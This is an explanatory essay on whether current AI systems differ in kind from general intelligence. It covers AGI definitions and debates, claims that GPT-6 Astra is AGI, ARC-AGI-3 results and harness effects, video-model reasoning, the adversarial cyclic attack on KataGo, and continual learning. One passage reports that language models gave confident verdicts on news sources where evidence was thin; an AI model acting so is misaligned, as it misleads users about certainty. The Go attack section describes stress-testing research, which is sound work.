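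The comparison with computing can also count against Ruthenis's view, because the threshold for Turing completeness is low. Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours, is Turing-complete. So are some programming languages that are hardly usable for real work. Engineers passed this threshold decades ago, and computers have since improved almost entirely through speed, memory and better programs. If minds are like computers in this respect, current AI may have passed the threshold already, perhaps along with many animals, and would differ from people in degree.

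Ruthenis answers that Turing completeness is only a precondition. A mind also needs a planning method that can use any representation, and that method might be rare and hard to find. Universality in principle is of little use to a system that can't find good plans in a reasonable time. AIXI, for example, plans with every possible model of its environment, so it is as universal as a system could be, but practical approximations of it have never come close to ordinary neural networks at useful tasks.

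A gradual change can also look like a threshold from outside. One of Ruthenis's readers suggested comparing general intelligence to the sum

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each thing a system learns helps it learn *r* further things on average, then one lesson leads to a total of 2, including itself, when *r* is 0.5. The total is 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and it has no limit once *r* reaches 1. Small, equal improvements in the system's design might therefore raise *r* steadily while its abilities seem to explode. This would explain why humans look so different from other animals without requiring a special part in the human brain. The disagreement over whether general intelligence differs in degree or in kind would then be partly about whether to describe *r* or the total.

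### Are humans general?

Every argument so far assumes that people have general intelligence, which LeCun denied at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to humans because they can't easily imagine problems they are unable to think about. Chess is one of his examples. People are bad at it because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory, and machines beat them easily. But robots still can't do things that any cat can.

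Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it is likely to meet. In Hassabis's view, the brain is general because its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it more impressive that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the 747 than that people can play chess so well.

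LeCun said the disagreement was largely about words, according to an article on Webull. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, but said it is very inefficient at most computational problems.

Some arithmetic supports LeCun. A function that turns *n* yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer must give an answer for each of the 2ⁿ input combinations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. A brain that stored 10¹⁵ bits could be in 2^(10¹⁵) different states, about the number of functions of 50 inputs. It could represent almost none of the functions of 60 inputs, and an even smaller share of those with a million inputs, which is about the number of fibres in the nerve from one eye.

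But nearly all of those functions are patternless lists of answers that nobody needs to learn. Legg and Hutter's measure gives each patternless environment almost no weight, because no short program can describe it. LeCun is right if every problem counts equally, but Hassabis is right if only problems with some order count. Human brains evolved to solve problems in an orderly world, so we should expect them to seem general there.

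In his reply, Hassabis described AI foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots, as approximate Turing machines, like brains. Yet in 2026 he still placed AGI in the future, possibly within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. If brains and current models are universal in the same loose sense, universality cannot be what separates AGI from current models.

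LeCun rejects the word "general", but he still sees a gap between current AI and human intelligence, and he thinks closing it requires a different design. He thinks intelligence means predicting the consequences of actions and planning with those predictions, and he doesn't expect language models to achieve this by predicting tokens.

### "AGI has arrived"

These disagreements gained practical importance in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that at the launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". It was up to Astra's users to decide whether it qualified.

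Brockman's other remarks were vaguer. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler himself calls AGI a marketing term.

Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and promised another 400,000 of the processors that AI companies use. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

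Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and described the post as an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes both remarks, but the consulting firm sides with Huang for its own reasons. Marcus nevertheless called the model, Astra, impressive in a post that gleem quotes in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. He felt vindicated that Astra builds symbolic models of the world, which use explicit rules and symbols. He had urged AI developers to take this approach for years.

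Some economists argue that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates should rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to pay more. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a market that didn't seem to react. But this tests what investors believe about growth. A system could match an educated adult on every test in Hendrycks's list without changing interest rates if it was expensive or companies were slow to use it.

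A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which is linked to a research conference on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. The proposed tests vary widely. Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can converse like a person, and the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for it. The coffee test requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, while the employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

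Astra had strong results in mathematics, science and software, but nobody had tried it on several of the other proposals. The Society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's published proof for the Navier–Stokes problem counts against Ruthenis's forecast about science, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra only formalized and checked it.

The comparison includes ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. They agreed that a system able to do at least eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Most adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, but hardly anyone can do others, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy book or making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. That complaint is fair if AGI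 means doing what a typical person can do, but less so if it means doing anything that at least one person can do. The usual phrase "any task a human can" allows both readings.

Forrester had published its own definition a year earlier, which requires software to teach itself, work with others and build its own tools. Forrester judges that Astra only just qualifies, because it loses what it learns when a session ends. Setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to change them later to suit a result, but doesn't show that they are the right criteria.

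Before Astra appeared, Marcus had set out a fuller objection with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that people who now measure it by benchmarks or economic value have weakened the term. They also argue that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people.

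In one comparison, language models and human judges rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

Some of their evidence has dated quickly. They said that language models struggled with long chains of reasoning and that AI had solved mathematical problems mostly by recombining known techniques. Their case is also in tension with the definition they call the original standard, Legg and Hutter's, which counts only the rewards an agent earns, not how it earns them. By that standard, a difference in process matters only if it makes the system fail somewhere. The pigeon argument is best understood as a prediction that language models will fail when conditions change, which researchers can test.

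Even people who used the term AGI long before companies adopted it disagree about Astra and its predecessors. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who wrote with Peter Norvig in 2023 that AGI was already here, told Musser that it came with language. He argues that once a model predicts text well, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it to brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models don't separate language from other abilities in this way.

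Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a field, found that Astra only did faster what he could already do himself, and felt it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, objects to the resources it requires. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being and would have been trained on far less text, yet would learn and reason better.

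## What do tests on unfamiliar tasks show?

Marcus and his co-authors compare language models with trained pigeons, which implies that the models will fail when conditions change. To test this, researchers need tasks that a model couldn't have practised, which are hard to find when it has trained on much of the web.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to test AI systems on unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead.

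### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they wait for the player's move, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered so far. The designers rejected any level that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, except for some of the opening levels.

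The foundation paid 458 members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each. A game stayed in the set only if at least two of them finished it, so a game can count as "solvable by humans" even if most people who try it fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the 25 public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished the hardest.

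An AI system's score depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (actions the median person needed / actions the AI needed)²

The median covers only people who finished the level. If the median person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI scores 25 per cent, and if it needed 100 it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a system that finished only the first level of every such game, in as many actions as the median person, would score about 7 per cent.

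Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience of a game it needs, not how much time or money.

### From under 1 per cent to 100

The scores rose very quickly. These come from the launch figures and from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that the foundation keeps up to date:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score (per cent) |
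|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50 |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 or 99.9, depending on the harness |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72 |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09 |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00 |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a pattern in the spring failures, based on 160 recorded runs. Most often, a model identified what a single action did but didn't work out how that action fitted into the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should aim the container before pouring. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger. In another game, Opus finished the first level despite misinterpreting what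 clicking did, then repeated the mistake on the second level and made no progress.

These mistakes fit Ruthenis's picture of a language model as a store of familiar procedures with blanks to fill in. But within months, newer language models had mostly stopped making them.

Part of the improvement depended on the harness. A model receives a new request for every move, and the harness determines what it can carry over from earlier ones. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries over only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own software to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to shorten long histories. Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and at least 96.7 per cent at every setting with the adapter. The weights were the same, so most of the 37-point gap between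 Astra's best Standard score and 100 per cent came from what it could remember between moves.

It isn't obvious which score is fairer. ARC Prize thinks an AGI should manage with the Standard harness, but people keep their train of thought between moves without special arrangements. OpenAI had already disputed the harness used for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that labs may use general settings open to every customer but not software built for the test.

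This rule is justified. Researchers built one harness with a few of the public games in mind, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. The success reflected what the researchers knew about the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either of its two official harnesses. Astra's score of 99.95 per cent in the table of results must come from the adapter, and the scores near 100 that followed probably do too.

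### What Astra did while playing

Astra's notes were unusually compact. For each game, it invented a shorthand that recorded the position of every control, the current length or location of each object, and the changes it planned to make, in order. Astra wrote down rules and planned with them, while the weaker models in spring had described single effects.

In a separate experiment, the testers let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, others for combat and the guards' patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

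On the levels it finished with the adapter, Astra used an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions than the median person. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even once they could win. Instead, a leading model that has worked out the rules usually needs about as many actions as a person. But Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

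ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived. Unlike most human work, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and only a few controls, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

That position is consistent, because a test of this kind can show that something is missing but can't show that nothing is. But it also means that low scores were weaker evidence of a difference in kind than they seemed. In July, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asked why a model that could work on unsolved mathematics would fail at games that most people can pick up in minutes. He suggested that the low scores might be a temporary effect of poor memory, and noted that the trend pointed to a perfect score by the end of the year. That projection was right,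 and Astra's results with the two harnesses suggest that poor memory explained much of the failure.

### Did developers train for the test?

One of Alberto's readers objected in advance that a score of 100 per cent would mean nothing, because developers would make large numbers of similar games and train their models on them. The test would then no longer show how the models handle unfamiliar tasks.

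ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests. These tests store colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention the test or the colours, yet the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours. The model had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the correct solutions, millions of times.

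The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this harder. Only 25 of the games are public, and the other 110 are more difficult and mostly use different rules. All official scores come from private games. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

These precautions make it unlikely that Astra had memorized solutions, but they don't rule out that it had practiced on thousands of invented games. Such practice would matter a lot under Chollet's definition, which measures the skill a system gains relative to its experience. It would matter less if the question is only whether a system can handle a game it has never seen, since the human players had also spent years using screens and buttons and solving puzzles.

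The scores give the objection some support. GPT-5.6 had already scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.78 on ARC-AGI-3, so mastering one kind of puzzle had not prepared it for the next. A new format would be a better test than more games of the same kind. ARC Prize is working on another version, and if existing models do well on it before their developers have seen it, training for the test will no longer be a good explanation.

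### A diffusion language model on the same tests

ARC Prize has also tested a preview of Inception's Mercury 3, the diffusion language model, which makes it possible to compare two of the ways of generating text. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | Diffusion | 88.5 | 61.8 | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Autoregressive | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |
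| Muse Spark Open | Autoregressive | 89.0 | 57.5 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.5 | Autoregressive | 87.2 | 52.6 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4.7 | Autoregressive | 90.2 | 61.4 | 10.05 |

Mercury 3 and Haiku 5.5 perform about equally on the grid puzzles. A model that revises a whole block of text at once can therefore work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples about as well as small autoregressive models do.

Mercury's score on the games is the lowest in the table, but this is weak evidence about diffusion. Autoregressive models with similar results on the puzzles scored between 0.32 and 10.05 per cent on the games. Every autoregressive model tested at the launch in March scored below 1 per cent, so a score that low is not a sign of a faulty design.

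The models also differ in size and training. Inception has put speed first, and The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* describes Mercury 2 as comparable in quality to other companies' fast models. *The Next Step for dLLMs*, by Inception's chief executive, Ermon, announced a $50 million funding round, a tiny fraction of the largest developers' budgets. A fair test would train a diffusion model and an autoregressive model of the same size on the same data, as Nie and colleagues did on a smaller scale, and give both the same harness.

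### New mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid the objection about practice, because nobody can train a model on a proof that doesn't exist yet. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples from 2026. One is OpenAI's AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. The other is a reported formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In July, Alberto credited new models with refuting a conjecture of Paul Erdős.

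In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Ruthenis forecast that larger language models would never found new sciences by themselves. Read strictly, the forecast still holds, because solving a famous problem is not founding a science. Ruthenis's reason for it, that language models are limited to procedures they learned in training, is less well supported. If such procedures can solve open mathematical problems, the limit is much less severe than the forecast implied.

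Leading developers now train nearly all their language models with rewards and run them as agents. Ruthenis could also answer that such systems are more than language models, but that would narrow the forecast to unmodified language models, and it would no longer be about current AI.

Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. ARC Prize argued in the spring that models do well where they have a great deal of background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and mathematics has both. Results are less impressive in research without such checks. In an *R&D World* article on Astra, Buntz (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents each had six days and $3,000 to do their own research. They read the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers competently, but they kept pursuing weak ideas and made poor use of reviewers' comments. The reviewers recommended rejecting the papers.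 This finding may not apply to the systems that produced the mathematical results.

### Questions that people find easy

Kelly and colleagues at Google collected problems at the other extreme. One picture shows several mugs of coffee, and the question is how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another problem is to name the colour of the third letter of every word in a neon sign.

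Their test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout, so a system that can do one should be able to do them all. Each model answered each question six times. The usual measure is the share of correct answers, but Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be correct. For a model that gets five out of six right, the usual score is 83 per cent, but the chance of four correct answers is 5 in 15, or 33 per cent. To score a family, the team multiplied the chances for its four questions.

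The best five of the 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent of single answers right. On the stricter measure, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row, they averaged 85.8 per cent. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers were on questions of visual perception. Longer reasoning improved results on text much more than on pictures, as one would expect if the models misread the pictures before reasoning about them.

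The team chose questions in a way that makes the models look worse than they are. It kept a question only if at least one of a group of earlier models had got it wrong and reviewers agreed that a mistake would look absurd. The test can therefore show that such mistakes happen, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

Individual people scored 90.8 per cent on these questions, below the best models' score for a single try, even though the team had kept only questions that at least three of four people answered correctly. Each person answered each question once, so nobody knows how often people would get all sixteen answers right.

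Another test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), avoids part of this problem. Its designers chose 2,876 questions about pictures that people can answer reliably, whether or not models can. Models show consistent weaknesses on these questions too, so the weakness in vision is not just a product of how Google picked its questions.

This weakness gives little support to the one-family claim because it concerns language models that take pictures as input. AlphaZero doesn't process photographs, and systems that generate pictures may have different strengths.

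### Video generators on tasks nobody trained them for

Google DeepMind's Veo 3 generates video by removing noise, as a diffusion image generator does for a single picture. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues gave it a starting picture and an instruction, then checked whether the video showed the solution to a problem. In a maze test, for example, they asked for a video of a mouse finding its way to some cheese without crossing the walls.

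The tests covered 62 kinds of task, with twelve videos for each. A success rate of 8 per cent means one of the twelve videos was right.

| Task | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Sharpening a blurred photograph | 100 |
| Outlining every edge in a photograph | 92 |
| Showing what happens to a rock released in water | 83 |
| Filling in a small Sudoku | 67 |
| Leading the mouse through the maze | 17 |
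| Popping numbered bubbles in the right order | 8 |
| Working out a rule from example grids, as in ARC-AGI-1 | 8 |

Success could also be superficial. When the task was to remove a walnut from an aquarium, Veo 3 showed a person doing this with a tool in 92 per cent of videos, but the tool stayed clear of the glass in only 8 per cent.

A language model rewrites the user's instructions before Veo 3 receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku. They checked that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles and robot navigation tasks from the picture alone. Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written as text characters, but generally struggled with mazes in pictures. Drawing the route step by step seems to help when the problem is presented visually.

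Larger experiments also found broad but unreliable ability. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of 5 × 5 mazes in at least one of ten attempts, while Veo 2, from about six months earlier, solved 14 per cent. In puzzles like "A is to B as C is to what?", Veo 3 could change an object's colour or size to match the example. When the example required turning or mirroring the object, it did worse than random guessing, which suggests that it was making a consistent mistake rather than answering at random.

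Veo 3 learned from so much video that it had surely seen some edge drawings and mazes, so "untrained" means only that its developers didn't set out to teach these tasks. Even so, learning to predict human-made data gave it a range of skills that nobody chose individually, as it did for language models. This further supports grouping video generators with language models. The figures are from 2025 and are a poor guide to the best video generators now, given the improvement between two versions in half a year.

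### How to beat a superhuman Go program

AlphaZero can't attempt most of these tasks because it can only take a board as input. But researchers can test similar programs on unfamiliar positions in the games they play.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search could run KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

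The resulting strategy is known as the cyclic attack. The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere until it is too late. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports a success rate above 97 per cent. It also reports that the strategy works against other superhuman programs and that an amateur can copy it. The attacker itself loses to ordinary amateurs.

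*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this attack. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had begun starting some of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table shows how many simulations the defending program ran for each move. KataGo needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

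| Defence | Simulations per move | Games the new attacker won (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known positions (2023 version) | 4,096 | 65 |
| Practice from known positions (2024 version) | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | 65,536 | 42 |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

Each kind of practice worked well against the attacks KataGo had practised on, but failed against slightly different ones. The attacks also took little computation. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent as much as the defence, although it won only 4 per cent when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations. More search also helped the 2023 version. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the attacker's success rate against that version fell from 65 to 27 per cent at 65,536 simulations.

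One new attack, which involved no ring, led KataGo to give away two stones as if it could recapture. But a rule against repeating positions forbade the recapture, and KataGo's network received information about which moves that rule excluded. The attacker won 91 per cent of its games this way when KataGo ran 512 simulations per move.

No human champion has faced an opponent who could practise endlessly against an unchanging copy of them, and such an opponent might find weaknesses in people too. But people don't make the specific mistakes that KataGo does. An experienced player can explain the cyclic attack to a beginner, who then recognizes the danger in rings of other shapes and sizes, while KataGo didn't learn the general idea even from many games' worth of examples.

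The transformer also lost, so the convolutional network cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose a bad habit. If they are right, the fault is specific to game-playing agents and is no evidence that they belong in one family with language and diffusion systems. They also allow that the cause may be deep learning in general. The language models that answered one version of an easy question correctly and missed the next are a loose parallel. If deep learning is the cause, all three kinds of system might share the fault, but it would separate them from general intelligence only if removing it required a new design. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might be enough to remove it.

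## Do fixed weights and the need for vast data set all three apart?

KataGo kept losing to the cyclic attack partly because its weights were fixed, so it couldn't learn from its losses. ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion also keep their weights fixed in use, and critics often call this the clearest difference between current AI and a mind. The other common criticism is that these systems need far more experience than a person does. Either property supports the one-family claim only if it passes the three-part test: all three kinds of system must have it, a general intelligence must lack it, and removing it must require a new design.

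### Why developers freeze the weights

Training by gradient descent doesn't have to stop. OpenAI could run the training program after every conversation and adjust ChatGPT's weights a little each time. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers rarely do this because the new data usually have either too much effect on the network or too little. Instead, developers have commonly discarded the network and trained another on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

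Companies also have a practical reason to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that the test reports, security reviews and outside approvals for a released model all refer to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights invalidates them. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same, though one of the eight steps in its argument is still open.

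### What happens when training continues

One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Each training step lowers the score of every token except the correct one, so continued training on Korean text alone can only lower the scores of tokens that never occur in Korean. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments that froze different parts of language models in turn. Most of the forgetting was in the output weights of tokens that rarely or never appeared in the new text.

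The usual training program makes this worse. Adam, the most common version of gradient descent, divides each weight's average slope by a measure of that slope's typical size:

step = step size × average slope / (√(average squared slope) + ε)

Suppose one token's slope stays at 0.01 and an unused token's stays at 0.000001. With ε at its usual 0.00000001, both fractions are close to 1, so the unused token moves about as far as the other, even though its slope is 10,000 times smaller. With ε at 0.0001, the unused token moves only a hundredth as far. Raising ε for the output weights alone removed between 39 and 68 per cent of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings tested (training was unstable in the other), and the models still learned the new material equally well. In one case, also mixing in some of the old training text raised the reduction to about 80 per cent.

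So changing a single line of code can remove much, but not all, of the forgetting. Making a model larger may not help, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger language models forgot more.

Dohare and colleagues studied a different failure, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. They took 1,000 classes of photographs, such as cats and school buses, and paired them to make up to half a million small tasks. A network learned to tell one pair apart, then moved on to the next. The tasks didn't get harder, so a fall in its score could only come from the network getting worse at learning. It scored up to 88 per cent on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no inner layers.

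In a second experiment, a larger network learned 100 classes, five at a time, while continuing to train on the old ones. The earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 classes. By the end, the network's accuracy was 5 per cent lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100.

The worst failure was in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk, and every 2 million steps the team changed how slippery the floor was. The standard learning method worked until the first change, then did worse and worse. Even on a floor that never changed, the robot improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt.

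Most units in the networks had come to output 0 for every input. In the common type of network, such a unit also has a slope of 0, so gradient descent can't make it active again. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random weights at each step. With it, the networks kept learning for as long as the experiments ran. A penalty on large weights often helped too. AlphaZero's loss contains one, which may partly explain why it could learn for 700,000 steps from games that kept changing. The penalty doesn't fully solve the problem, because the network that learned 100 classes was also trained with one.

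Sutton's group concludes that gradient descent is not enough by itself and needs a random element. All three kinds of system use gradient descent, so they would share this fault. But the group tested small networks and considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Developers train language models in several long stages, and the later stages still work, so any loss of plasticity in these models must be slower or milder than in the small networks.

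### Can notes do the work of learning?

Many people reply that a language model can learn without changing its weights. For example, a model can play a new card game after reading the rules. Developers extend this with files of notes that the model writes for itself, and with retrieval, in which a program searches stored documents and adds the relevant ones to the input. Using notes, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on most levels of unfamiliar games.

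If this counts as learning, the language model can learn with frozen weights, so the three systems do not all share an inability to learn. AlphaZero's input is only a board, with no place for a note, and Stable Diffusion begins each picture with new noise and a prompt.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks it doesn't count. In his view, a real learning algorithm has one rule for choosing actions and another for permanently changing the weights, so it becomes more competent the longer it runs. His examples are DQN, AlphaZero and the human brain. He means AlphaZero together with its training program, so in this respect he groups it with humans.

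In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes considers systems that learn by imitation, as language models do in pretraining. His example is a transformer that is trained to predict every move DQN makes in Breakout, from its first random attempts to its last expert ones, and is then frozen. To keep imitating DQN as it improves, the transformer would have to work out, with fixed weights, the effect of millions of changes to DQN's weights. Byrnes calls this impossible. A network that imitates people has the same difficulty, because people also change as they learn.

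In the discussion that followed, Byrnes offered a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text without any linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that it could not go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrix multiplication, and information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so the number of layers limits how many ideas it can build on one another. Processing starts again from the bottom layer for every new token. By contrast, the connections in a student's brain change over weeks of study, until she can easily read a page that once made no sense to her.

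One critic answered that written reasoning gets around the limit. A result from the top layer becomes a token, which goes back in at the bottom so that the next run can build on it. A model trained with rewards might learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers. Byrnes replied that such notes only add to the textbook, and the model still has to understand all of it in one run. The critic accepted that current models would fail the experiment but thought larger ones might not.

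Another reader suggested a counterexample, an agent that trained on records of a "teacher" agent's learning and then seemed to learn faster than the teacher had. Byrnes pointed out that the records probably included the teacher's later successes. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game can copy the winning strategy in five minutes without having learned how to learn. A fair test would end the records before the teacher becomes good, then check whether the student overtakes it. The reader conceded the point for that experiment but mentioned a newer system that adapts to unfamiliar tasks after training only on randomly generated ones.

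Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so Byrnes's prediction is still a guess. His argument about imitation seems right, but he says it doesn't show that language models are unintelligent or can't reach superintelligence. It also doesn't cover a model whose developers add a program that collects new experience and trains the model on it.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives some evidence that notes kept in context can replace only some kinds of learning. It tested language models as new subjects arrived, facts went out of date and agents gained experience. Compressing the context saved computation but did little to help models learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use kept up best with changed facts, but was sensitive to errors in the rewards.

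### Changing the weights after release

Researchers have several ways to update a model after its release through further training. A common one is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, which has about 16.8 million entries, the correction might be the product of two tables, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, with 65,536 entries in total. Training these takes less memory and computation than training the full table, and it tends to cause less forgetting because it can't change the model as much. People often use LoRA to teach Stable Diffusion a new face or style from a handful of pictures.

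Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, skips the training run by having a second network read a document and output the correction directly. Byrnes doesn't consider this real continual learning, which he thinks requires new understanding, not just storing new information.

His distinction has some support even for single facts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) wrote facts into models one after another and found that a model could recite a new fact more easily than use it. Models answered unfamiliar questions about a fact better after training on varied wordings of it than after training on one repeated sentence. Some forgetting was also incomplete, since a model could stop giving the right answer while its probabilities still showed a trace of the fact.

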